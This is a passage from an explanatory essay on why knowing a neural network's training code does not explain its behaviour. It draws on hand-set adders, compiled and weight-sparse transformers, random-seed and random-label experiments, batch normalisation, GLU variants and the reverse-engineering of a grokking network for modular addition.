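In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 186 others each stopped just one. Each of those 186 does a small part of some general job, such as adding binary digits, and one game happened to need that part while it was starting. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might wrongly conclude that some of its parts were specialised for a single behaviour, as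 if the chip had transistors just for Donkey Kong.

Other methods also gave results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method that reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns correctly picked out the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but it was far from explaining how the chip runs a program. A method for working out which regions influence which found some real connections and missed others.

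The builder of microgpt has the same complete access to the network that Jonas and Kording had to the chip, and their study shows that this access may explain little. It also shows how easily a person can misidentify a part's purpose. Jonas and Kording could recognize their errors only because they could compare their results with the chip's design. A builder who finds an attention head that seems to attend to vowels has no such design to check that interpretation against.

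The experiment doesn't rule out working out the chip from its parts. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, and say they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, instead of starting a whole game. They would also have done better if they had known to look for adders. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a reply to the paper, suggests describing the chip one module at a time and then combining the descriptions, but notes that nobody knows whether the brain divides into such modules. The same doubt applies to a trained network, because the 6502's designers put its adders there, while training may or may not produce such distinct modules.

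Jonas and Kording recommend that researchers test their methods on systems people already understand, such as the chip, before trusting those methods on a brain. Neural network researchers can do the same with networks whose weights someone chose by hand.

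## Networks with hand-set or deliberately readable weights

The arithmetic of neural networks is not itself hard to understand, since people can explain some networks after choosing every weight in them. One such network has ten weights, each +1 or −1, and finds which of two numbers is smaller. It is described in *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks from the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit.

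### Ten weights

The network is recurrent, which means that it reads its inputs one at a time and carries a few numbers over from each step to the next. This one carries two, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. When it reads a number $x$, it replaces them with

$$a_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-a + b + x) \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - x)$$

After the second number, it outputs $a - b$ for the first position and $b - a$ for the second, and picks the position with the larger output. The ten weights are the signs in front of $a$, $b$ and $x$ in these four expressions.

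Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the 3, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 0, because ReLU turns −3 into 0. After the 5, $a$ is $-3 + 0 + 5 = 2$, and $b$ is 0 again. The outputs are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 was.

It is easy to prove that the network is right for every pair of unequal numbers. Call them $x_0$ and $x_1$. After the first number, $a$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $b$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. One of these is always 0, and $a - b$ equals $x_0$ whether $x_0$ is positive or negative. Putting that into the formulas for the second step gives

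$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$$

By the same reasoning, the first output, $a - b$, is now $x_1 - x_0$, and the second is $x_0 - x_1$. The first output is larger exactly when $x_0$ is the smaller number.

Someone who has followed this proof can pass all four tests of understanding. They know that the network needs two neurons because ReLU can't store a negative number, so $b$ stores the size of $x_0$ when $x_0$ is negative. To find the larger number instead, they would reverse the signs of the four output weights. They can also predict that if the network reads a third number, $a - b$ becomes the third number minus the second plus the first. That value is useless for ranking three numbers, so they would know that the task needs a different design.

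The network uses the same operations as the neurons in microgpt: multiplication, addition and ReLU. So these operations don't make a network obscure. But the weights in this example are unusually tidy, and a network can give exactly the same answers with weights that look arbitrary. If you multiply everything going into a ReLU neuron by 2.5 and divide everything coming out of it by 2.5, the rest of the network can't be affected. Doing this to $a$ with 2.5 and to $b$ with 0.4 gives the weights on the right:

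| Weights | Tidy version | Rescaled version |
|---|---|---|
| From $x$ to $a$, $b$ | 1, −1 | 2.5, −0.4 |
| From $a$, $b$ to the new $a$ | −1, 1 | −1, 6.25 |
| From $a$, $b$ to the new $b$ | 1, −1 | 0.16, −1 |
| From $a$, $b$ to the first output | 1, −1 | 0.4, −2.5 |
| From $a$, $b$ to the second output | −1, 1 | −0.4, 2.5 |

For 3 and 5, the outputs are still 2 and −2. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it doesn't push training toward the weights in the left column. ARC worked out the tidy weights by studying a trained network of the same design, which gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC's first step was to undo this kind of rescaling.

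Ten weights are very few, though, and the trained two-weight network from earlier was also easy to understand. A better comparison is a harder task that people have solved both by training a network and by calculating the weights.

### Adding ten-digit numbers

AdderBoard (2026) is a contest to make the smallest transformer (a network that uses attention, like microgpt) that can add two ten-digit numbers. Its organizer, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, started it after asking two AI coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. One agent's adder had 6,080 parameters and the other's had 1,644. Entries have to get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right and write the answer one digit at a time. The code that runs the network can't contain anything specific to addition, so the network itself has to carry digits.

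The contest ranks trained and hand-set networks separately. In April 2026, the smallest trained network on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-set one had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already described a smaller trained network in March, with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a hand-set one with 5. Both answered all 10,010 test sums correctly. An AI agent designed the 5-parameter network in eight minutes, for $1.05, by calculating the weights from the rules of the task.

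The five-parameter network has to line up the digits, add each pair and carry, as people do on paper. It receives both numbers with the units first and a 0 after each number, so matching digits are always 11 places apart. It labels the places with a wave that repeats every 11 places, and one attention head uses these labels to find the current pair of digits and average them.

To add the pair, the network treats digits as angles, like marks spaced 36° apart on a clock face with ten hours. It doubles the average of the pair to get the sum, adds 36° if there is a carry, and outputs the digit whose mark is closest to the resulting angle. A total of 15 is 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, so it lands on the mark for 5 and the ten drops out automatically.

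A second attention head determines whether there is a ten to carry, using the previous pair and the digit that the network has just written for it. Let $s$ be the sum of that pair and $o$ the digit written. If the pair produced a carry, $s - o$ is 10, or 9 if another carry had come in from the right. Otherwise it is 0 or −1. The head computes a third of this difference, and the network carries if the result is above 1.5.

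Here is how it adds 58 and 67:

| Pair | Carry | Total | Angle | Digit written | $(s - o)/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7 | 0 | 15 | 180° | 5 | 3.33, so carry |
| 5, 6 | 1 | 12 | 72° | 2 | 3, so carry |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 36° | 1 | −0.33, so no carry |

Read from the bottom up, the digits are 125. All five parameters have a reason behind them:

| Parameter | What it is for |
|---|---|
| 36° | The angle for one digit, a tenth of a circle |
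| 2 | Turns the average of two digits into their sum |
| 1.5 × 36° | The threshold for carrying, halfway between 0 and 3 digits |
| 30 | Makes the carry almost exactly 0 or 1 |
| 60 | Makes each head ignore nearly everything except the places it needs |

Knowing these reasons makes the network easy to modify. To make it add in base 8, you would change 36° to 45° and stop it from choosing the digits 8 and 9. The threshold could stay the same because, at 45° per digit, a third of 7 digits is 105°, still well above 54°.

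Zarechnev's trained network also places the digits on a circle, because Zarechnev designed it that way, but the spacing of about 7.7° per digit came from training. Nobody had a reason for that value beforehand. The ten digits cover only 69° of the circle, so 10 doesn't land on the same point as 0, and the network has to drop the ten in some other way. Another parameter ended up at 14.92, about four times as large as its neighbours. Zarechnev thinks it makes the network more sensitive to each digit's position, but had to study the trained weights to work that out.

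### What the difference in size means

The gap between 5 and 57 seems to come partly from letting training find the weights. A hand-set network shows that suitable weights exist, but training also has to reach them by small steps from a random start. With an earlier version of his network, Zarechnev found that only about one random start in ten led to correct addition. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are very rare in random sums. When Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples involve a lot of carrying, all three starts he tried succeeded.

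Training may not be able to find some hand-set designs. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a network that stores the whole running total as a single number, which takes more digits of precision than networks normally use in training. The network's developer doubts that training could feasibly find such weights.

The exact ratio means little, however, because people count parameters differently. That same network has 95 if you count every nonzero weight, 36 if you ignore those that only copy a value, and 28 if you let two parts share numbers. A later version in *TinyAdder* has 9, which its developer admits stretches the rules. In Ganesan's project, agents cut the five parameters to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. The network still did the same arithmetic, and a stricter count still gave five.

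AdderBoard also doesn't count fixed position labels, such as the 11-place wave, as parameters. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest that also counts frozen weights and stored tables of numbers. The hand-set and trained categories also contain different architectures. Zarechnev estimates that training requires 1.43 times as many parameters, by comparing a trained model's 57 with a hand-set design's 40. Comparing 57 with the 10 on April's leaderboard gives a factor of 5.7.

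A small network can still be hard to understand. Zarechnev got from 67 parameters to 57 by using one table of ten weights for three purposes: preparing digits for attention, passing on the neurons' results and scoring the possible answers. This makes each of those weights harder to explain, because changing one affects all three. The leaderboard can show how small an adder can be, but for understanding, it matters more that someone could justify the 36° before the network ran.

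### Compiling a program into weights

A compiler can work out a network's weights so that people don't have to. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes one that turns readable code into transformer weights instead of machine instructions. The code is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformers can do.

One of their programs calculates, at each letter of a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

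1. It lists the program's operations and which ones depend on which. Here, the program marks each letter as "x" or not, then averages the marks.
2. It works out what values each variable can have. A mark is 0 or 1.
3. It turns each operation into a piece of network. Neurons look up the mark for each letter, and an attention head averages the marks so far.
4. It puts the pieces into layers, so that the marks are ready before the head needs them.
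5. It reserves separate places for each variable in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. This network has 14 places: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction.
6. It writes out the tables of weights.

You can therefore read the finished network by looking up what each place is for. The same method works for longer programs, including ones that sort numbers or check whether brackets balance.

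Lindner and colleagues then trained part of a compiled network, which provided the most direct evidence that training can make a readable network hard to read. They took the sorting network and added a table that compressed its list of numbers into a shorter one. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only this table to match the original network's results at every layer, as well as its final answers.

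The squeezed network sorted almost perfectly, but its intermediate results no longer matched the original's. Their average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The compiled network had used a separate place for each position a number could move to, while the squeezed one seems to have stored the position as the size of a single number. So the program was no longer a reliable guide to how the network worked, even though the answers were still right. Training wasn't the only change, since the network also had less room, but nobody specified the new way of storing positions. Lindner and colleagues could find the discrepancy because they knew what every place had originally meant.

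This approach is limited because a compiler needs a program to compile. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way. The developer of the running-total adder makes the same point: "I can hand code this one but not the one for writing poetry."

### Training a network so that people can read it

For tasks that nobody can program, researchers can train a network but restrict the weights that training can produce. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until the sparsest networks had only about 1 in 1,000 left. Each neuron was then connected to only a few others, so there were fewer connections to trace.

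The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still make it when every other part was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

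The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it, so the network can close the text with the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. Because attention computes averages, the circuit measures what share of the preceding text consists of opening brackets, rather than how many there are. Gao and colleagues realised that this should cause mistakes. Two opening brackets among 20 symbols give the same average as one among 10, so the network should treat a long list inside another list as a simple list. The full network did leave off the second bracket on long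 lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake, so the researchers had learned something about networks that they hadn't made readable.

That is a much better result than the builder of microgpt can get from the code, but it took the researchers extra work. Their training program forces weights to zero but contains nothing about quotation marks or averaging brackets. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained, and chose those three because they looked simple. Even the quotation-mark circuit isn't fully separate from the rest of the network. Its four main parts have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only nine.

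*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in these sparse networks can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. That comes closer to Naur's standard, although people still have to find the explanations after training.

A weight-sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the network worse at predicting code. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and predicts code better, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a readable version of the most capable models, and they acknowledge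 that such models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

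## Experiments that keep the code fixed and change one thing

If the code explained how a trained network behaves, networks trained with the same code would behave alike. Researchers have tested this by changing only the data or the random seed. They have also altered single components of the code to test whether people's reasons for including them are right.

### True labels and random labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and lorries. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network on the 50,000 training photographs. Then they gave each of these photographs a random label, so that one frog might be labelled a lorry and the next a cat, and trained the same network again with the same settings.

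| Labels | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The second network did no better on the new photographs than guessing, which would get about 10% right, so it had learned nothing useful. It had memorised 50,000 arbitrary answers, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. A larger network reproduced 95.2% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

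These networks have more than enough capacity to memorise random labels. A random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits to record, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. The CIFAR-10 network has 1,649,402 weights, so it needs to store an average of only about a tenth of a bit in each.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with two layers can fit any labels at all if it has enough neurons. You can see why from three examples, with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and arbitrary labels 1, 0 and 1. Use one neuron per example:

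$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

Only the first neuron is on when $x = 1$, so $w_1$ must be 1. At $x = 2$ the first neuron contributes 2, so $w_2$ must be −2 to bring the total down to 0. At $x = 3$ the first two contribute −1, so $w_3$ must be 2. Each new example adds a neuron that is off for all the earlier examples, so its weight can correct the new answer without changing the earlier ones. The network is no use on other inputs. For an input of 4 it gives 2, which isn't one of the labels.

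The architecture and learning rule can't fully explain the 85.75%, because the network that scored 9.78% had the same ones. The explanation must also involve the labels. Older statistical guarantees leave the labels out too. They limit the gap between training and test accuracy by measuring how flexible a type of network is, whatever the data. Here the gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, so a limit that covers both must be at least 90 points, which makes it almost useless for predicting the gap with true labels.

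Measures against memorising can't be the main explanation either. With weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and random cropping of the pictures, the network classified 89.05% of new photographs correctly. Without them, it still classified 85.75% correctly.

The code matters too. A plain network with one layer of 512 neurons and no convolution also fitted the true labels perfectly, but classified only 50.51% of new photographs correctly. Explaining the better network's success therefore requires looking at both the code and the data.

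### Why the networks don't simply memorise

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that this puzzle has an old solution. A model can be flexible enough to fit any data and still yield a simple function when one fits. For example, you can fit points on a graph with a polynomial that includes powers of $x$ up to 150, but penalize the higher powers more. If the points lie on a line, the polynomial will be a line. If they are noise, it will use the high powers to pass through them all. Wilson also reproduces the experiment on partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a statistical method older than modern deep learning.

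The argument can be made exact. Suppose you can compress the trained network into a file of $C$ bits, using a format chosen before you saw the data. With $n$ training examples, the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Take 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$. If the file has 2,000 bits, the limit is about 12 percentage points. A network that has memorised random labels needs at least about 166,000 bits, because the file has to contain the labels. The limit is then 107 points, which is no guarantee at all. So unlike the older guarantees, this one distinguishes the two networks. Wilson cites a limit of this kind for a network with millions of weights, which puts its error on CIFAR-10 below 16.6% with 95% probability.

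Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reply that the argument relies too heavily on the word "simple". How simple a single model is depends on the language used to describe it. For example, the curve $\sin(\alpha x)$ has only one adjustable number, but with a large $\alpha$ it can wiggle fast enough to match any labels on suitably chosen points. They grant that limits based on compression can be informative, but only if the networks that fit the data compress well. That requires an assumption about the data that they think nobody has adequately justified.

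This objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the code is enough. Wilson's answer also relies on real-world data tending to be simple. Photographs with true labels contain patterns that a fairly compact network can capture, which are missing when the labels are random. A builder can't learn this from the training code, and can find $C$ only after training, by compressing the weights.

### A hundred copies of BERT

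An experiment can keep the data fixed as well as the code. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

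On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. The worst copy got none of these right, the best got 66.2%, and the average was 19%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

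A copy can do well on the standard test by answering "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This shortcut rarely gives a wrong answer on that test, so the scores don't distinguish a copy that relies on it completely from one that also uses grammar.

The people who designed the harder test expected networks to learn the shortcut, and all 100 copies did to some degree. On passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", no copy scored above 4%. So someone who knew the data could predict the general weakness, but not which copies would partly overcome it on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

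*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the copies that handled word order fairly well and those that failed had weights in separate basins, or valleys, of the loss. Training moves the weights downhill, so a small difference early on can decide which valley a network ends up in, and after that it tends to stay there.

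BERT has no rule that makes it treat swapped sentences the same way whatever the order of its training examples, unlike a B-tree, whose rule makes it find the right record even if the customers signed up in a different order.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. Simpler models can have the same problem. In the early days of an epidemic, the number of cases grows at the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so early counts can't distinguish rates of 0.3 and 0.1 a day from rates of 0.5 and 0.3. But if nothing else changes, the standard model predicts that 94% of people will eventually catch the disease with the first pair of rates and 68% with the second.

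Some of the difference between seeds comes only from which questions happen to be on the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. The smaller one's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 would remain with an unlimited supply of test questions. For the larger BERT, nearly all of the variation would remain. A range from 0% to 66.2% is also far too wide to be explained by the choice of test questions.

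The size of the effect also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds was about 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 on another. The paper also found no evidence for a belief among programmers that 42, the seed in microgpt, gives better results than other seeds.

### Starting weights that differ by a millionth

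Even a tiny change to the starting weights can alter the trained network. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Trained networks can do this task with different algorithms. They fixed the seed, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 to the starting weights. After training, the groups of connected neurons were mostly in the same positions, but the connections from the second layer to the output were quite different.

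Over the 20,000 steps of training, a difference that grows by only 0.07% a step becomes a million times larger. Liu and colleagues suspect that training has many branching points, where a slight change sends it towards a different solution.

Their method was unusual because it penalised long connections and sometimes swapped neurons to shorten them. Since a swap either happens or doesn't, the final structure may be more sensitive to small changes than an ordinary network's. The networks also had similar overall layouts.

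*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) provides related evidence from ordinary language models. Changing both the starting weights and the data order made the final loss vary with a standard deviation of 0.0082, compared with 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Each estimate comes from just five runs, but they suggest that changing either one alone produces nearly as much variation as changing both. You would expect this if any small disturbance is enough to send training down a different path.

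### Language models trained from scratch

The copies of BERT shared nearly all of their starting weights, so repeating a language model's entire training is a fuller test. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar for almost every seed of a given size. The exceptions were two of the largest networks, whose loss had spiked during training.

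Networks with similar scores gave many different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between networks of the same size on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it reached only about 0.5. On four-option questions where chance agreement is 25%, that means two networks give the same answer about 63% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used some of the same networks to see when the differences arise. Early in training, the networks become more alike as they all learn how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use the preceding words and quickly become less alike, even though every network's loss keeps falling. Larger networks then slowly become more similar again, but the smallest never do. For rare words, the networks' predictions end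 up further apart than they were before training.

Some networks also fail to learn tasks that others of the same size learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these networks could continue a sequence that had begun to repeat, by predicting the symbol that came next the first time. With some random seeds, the small networks never learned to do this. The networks with 160 million and 410 million weights learned it with all ten seeds, but at different points in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise argues that scores on such tasks form separate clusters across seeds instead of spreading evenly around an average.

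Baherwani and colleagues explained more about why, finding that the ability appeared abruptly when several attention heads learned to attend to the right earlier symbols. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into a version of the network from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. But they found this by examining the weights at many stages of training, and no one could have found it from the code alone.

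The newest studies include larger networks and find similar results. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a network with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a range of tasks. But on a grammar test, an extra stage of training made one seed 0.3 points worse and another 0.9 points better. Researchers who trained only one network could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the extra stage helped.

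In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight runs of an ordinary training recipe produced five networks of similar quality and three that the researchers considered broken. They had to exclude these three before measuring how readable the weights were, because broken networks can look easier to understand than working ones.

Some evidence points the other way. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares the layers within each network and reports that the pattern of which layers resemble each other is very similar across three seeds. But two networks could share that pattern and still differ in what their layers compute. Most of these networks' parts also came from earlier training on logic, which may have made the networks more alike.

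Together, these studies suggest that a builder who knows the code and the data can expect much the same loss and average accuracy from one seed to the next, but not necessarily the same answer to a particular question, especially an unusual one like what follows "qwn".

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a well-known case of people writing part of the recipe, probably without knowing why it worked. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015. For each neuron, it takes the values from a batch of training examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. For example, 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Two trainable numbers then stretch and shift the results. This takes only a few lines of code and often makes training much faster.

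Ioffe and Szegedy explained that each layer's inputs keep changing during training because the layers before it are changing too, so the layer has to keep adjusting. They called this change in inputs internal covariate shift, and designed batch normalisation to reduce it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested that explanation by putting the shift back. They added random noise straight after batch normalisation and changed the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. If the explanation were right, training should have slowed down a lot, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the one without noise, and much better than the one without batch normalisation. The same noise stopped a network without batch normalisation from training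 at all.

The first measurement could have captured the wrong kind of shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the slopes for one layer changed after the earlier layers were updated. By that measure, networks with batch normalisation had about as much shift as networks without it, and often more.

Santurkar and colleagues propose that batch normalisation works by making the loss smoother. The slopes in the two-weight network were reliable only close to the current weights. With batch normalisation, slopes stay accurate over a longer distance, so training can safely take bigger steps. They measured this effect and proved a version of it under certain conditions. Other ways of rescaling the values gave a similar benefit, even when they made the layers' inputs less stable.

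That may not be the full explanation. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another one for networks with shortcuts around their blocks. Early in training, batch normalisation makes these networks rely mostly on the shortcuts, as if they had fewer layers. Researchers got similar results without batch normalisation by changing the starting weights or scaling each block's contribution. The two explanations are compatible, since relying on the shortcuts could be why the loss is smoother.

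A programmer who added batch normalisation to a network in 2016 could have given a fluent reason for using it, and so seemed to pass Naur's test of justifying each part. That reason was probably wrong, and it took an experiment to show this. The programmer could write the code correctly without knowing the right reason.

### Divine benevolence

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, didn't offer a reason at all. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, changed the layer of neurons that follows attention. Normally the layer computes one list of sums and applies a function such as ReLU. In Shazeer's versions, it computes two lists, applies a function to one of them and multiplies the lists together entry by entry:

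$$\text{output} = \big(g(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

This needs three tables of weights instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of weights the same. The best version lowered the loss on unseen text from 1.677 to 1.633. In shorter runs, the improvement was about ten times the typical variation between seeds, so it wasn't luck. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found a similar gain in a separate comparison. One of the versions, SwiGLU, was the most widely used in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

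One of Shazeer's versions left out $g$ and simply multiplied the two lists, so neither acted as a gate controlling how much of the other got through. Its loss was 1.648, better than the original gated design's 1.663, which suggests that gating does not explain the gain. Shazeer's paper offers no explanation for the new layers' success, attributing it, "as all else, to divine benevolence."

The remark is a joke, but it accurately describes what Shazeer knew. Anyone can write the formula in one line of code, and the experiments show that it helps, but neither the code nor the results explain why.

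### Why determining the weights doesn't explain them

Someone who thinks building a network teaches you how it works could object that the seed experiments changed part of the recipe. With the same code, data and seed, microgpt ends up with the same weights every time, so the full recipe determines the weights and therefore everything the network does.

That is true, with a small complication for larger networks. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and training can amplify the difference. To determine the weights exactly, the recipe would have to fix the order of additions too.

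But a procedure can determine a result without explaining it. Suppose you want the millionth digit after the decimal point in 1/7. A patient person could do a million steps of long division, find that it is 8, and still not know why. Someone else notices that dividing by 7 leaves only six possible remainders other than zero, so the digits have to repeat, and that they repeat 142857 every six places. A million is four more than a multiple of six, so the answer is the fourth digit, 8. This person can also find the two-millionth digit in a few seconds, when continuing the long division would take another million steps.

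Running microgpt's training loop is like doing the long division. It gives the right weights, but if you change the seed to 43, you have to run it again to learn what is different. Similarly, even with complete training records for the copy of BERT that scored 0% on swapped sentences and the one that scored 66.2%, you could follow every step without learning which of the many small steps made the difference.

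Still, being able to repeat a run exactly lets the builder do their own experiments. Suppose they suspect that microgpt puts "a" after "emm" because of the name Emma. Training uses only a small part of the list, so they can first check whether "emma" is among the names it uses. If it is, they can train the network with and without it, using several seeds because removing one name also changes the order of the others. If "a" becomes clearly less likely without "emma", the name is part of the cause.

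The builder would then know something about where the behaviour came from, but would still have to examine the weights to find out what rule the network follows.

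## Reverse-engineering small trained networks

Researchers have examined trained weights most thoroughly in small networks that do modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3, but modular addition can wrap around at any whole number.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a dial with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Their network is a one-layer transformer, like microgpt, but it has 512 neurons and roughly 225,000 weights. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and kept the rest for testing.

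The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. The training code doesn't specify how to add on a dial, so Nanda and colleagues had to study the weights to find out what the network had learned.

### Numbers as angles

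The method they found resembles adding hours on a clock. Each hour on an ordinary dial covers 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, a full turn plus 90°, and the number at 90° is 3.

The network doesn't store angles, though. Its embedding table holds a position on the circle for each number: the height above the centre, which is the cosine of the angle, and the distance to the right, which is the sine. To get from two positions to the position of the sum, the attention heads and neurons approximate two identities from school trigonometry:

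$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 7, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 8, they are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is level with the centre and as far right as possible, which is 3 o'clock.

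The last tables of weights then score every possible answer. An answer at angle $\gamma$ gets a score of $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$, which is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock.

On a dial with 113 hours, the numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the wrong answers on either side score 0.998, barely less than the right one. The network solves this by using several dials at once. On a dial with frequency $k$, consecutive numbers are $k$ times 3.2° apart, so numbers that are neighbours on one dial are far apart on another. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number along scores about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 numbers away, scores only 2.6.

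### Checking the explanation

Knowing the code helped Nanda and colleagues get started. The program multiplies the neurons' outputs by two tables of weights in turn, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single combined table. That table has 57,856 numbers and looks like noise. The researchers then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, were enough to reproduce the table with an error of less than 0.55%.

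Finding a pattern doesn't prove that the network relies on it, as Jonas and Kording's study of the Donkey Kong chip showed. So Nanda and colleagues also changed parts of the calculation and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with the trigonometric formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten waves from the neurons' outputs | 5.27 |

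Guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so the network is useless without the ten waves. Removing everything else makes it work slightly better. The explanation is still incomplete, because the formula leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained and 79 of the 512 neurons don't closely fit a single frequency.

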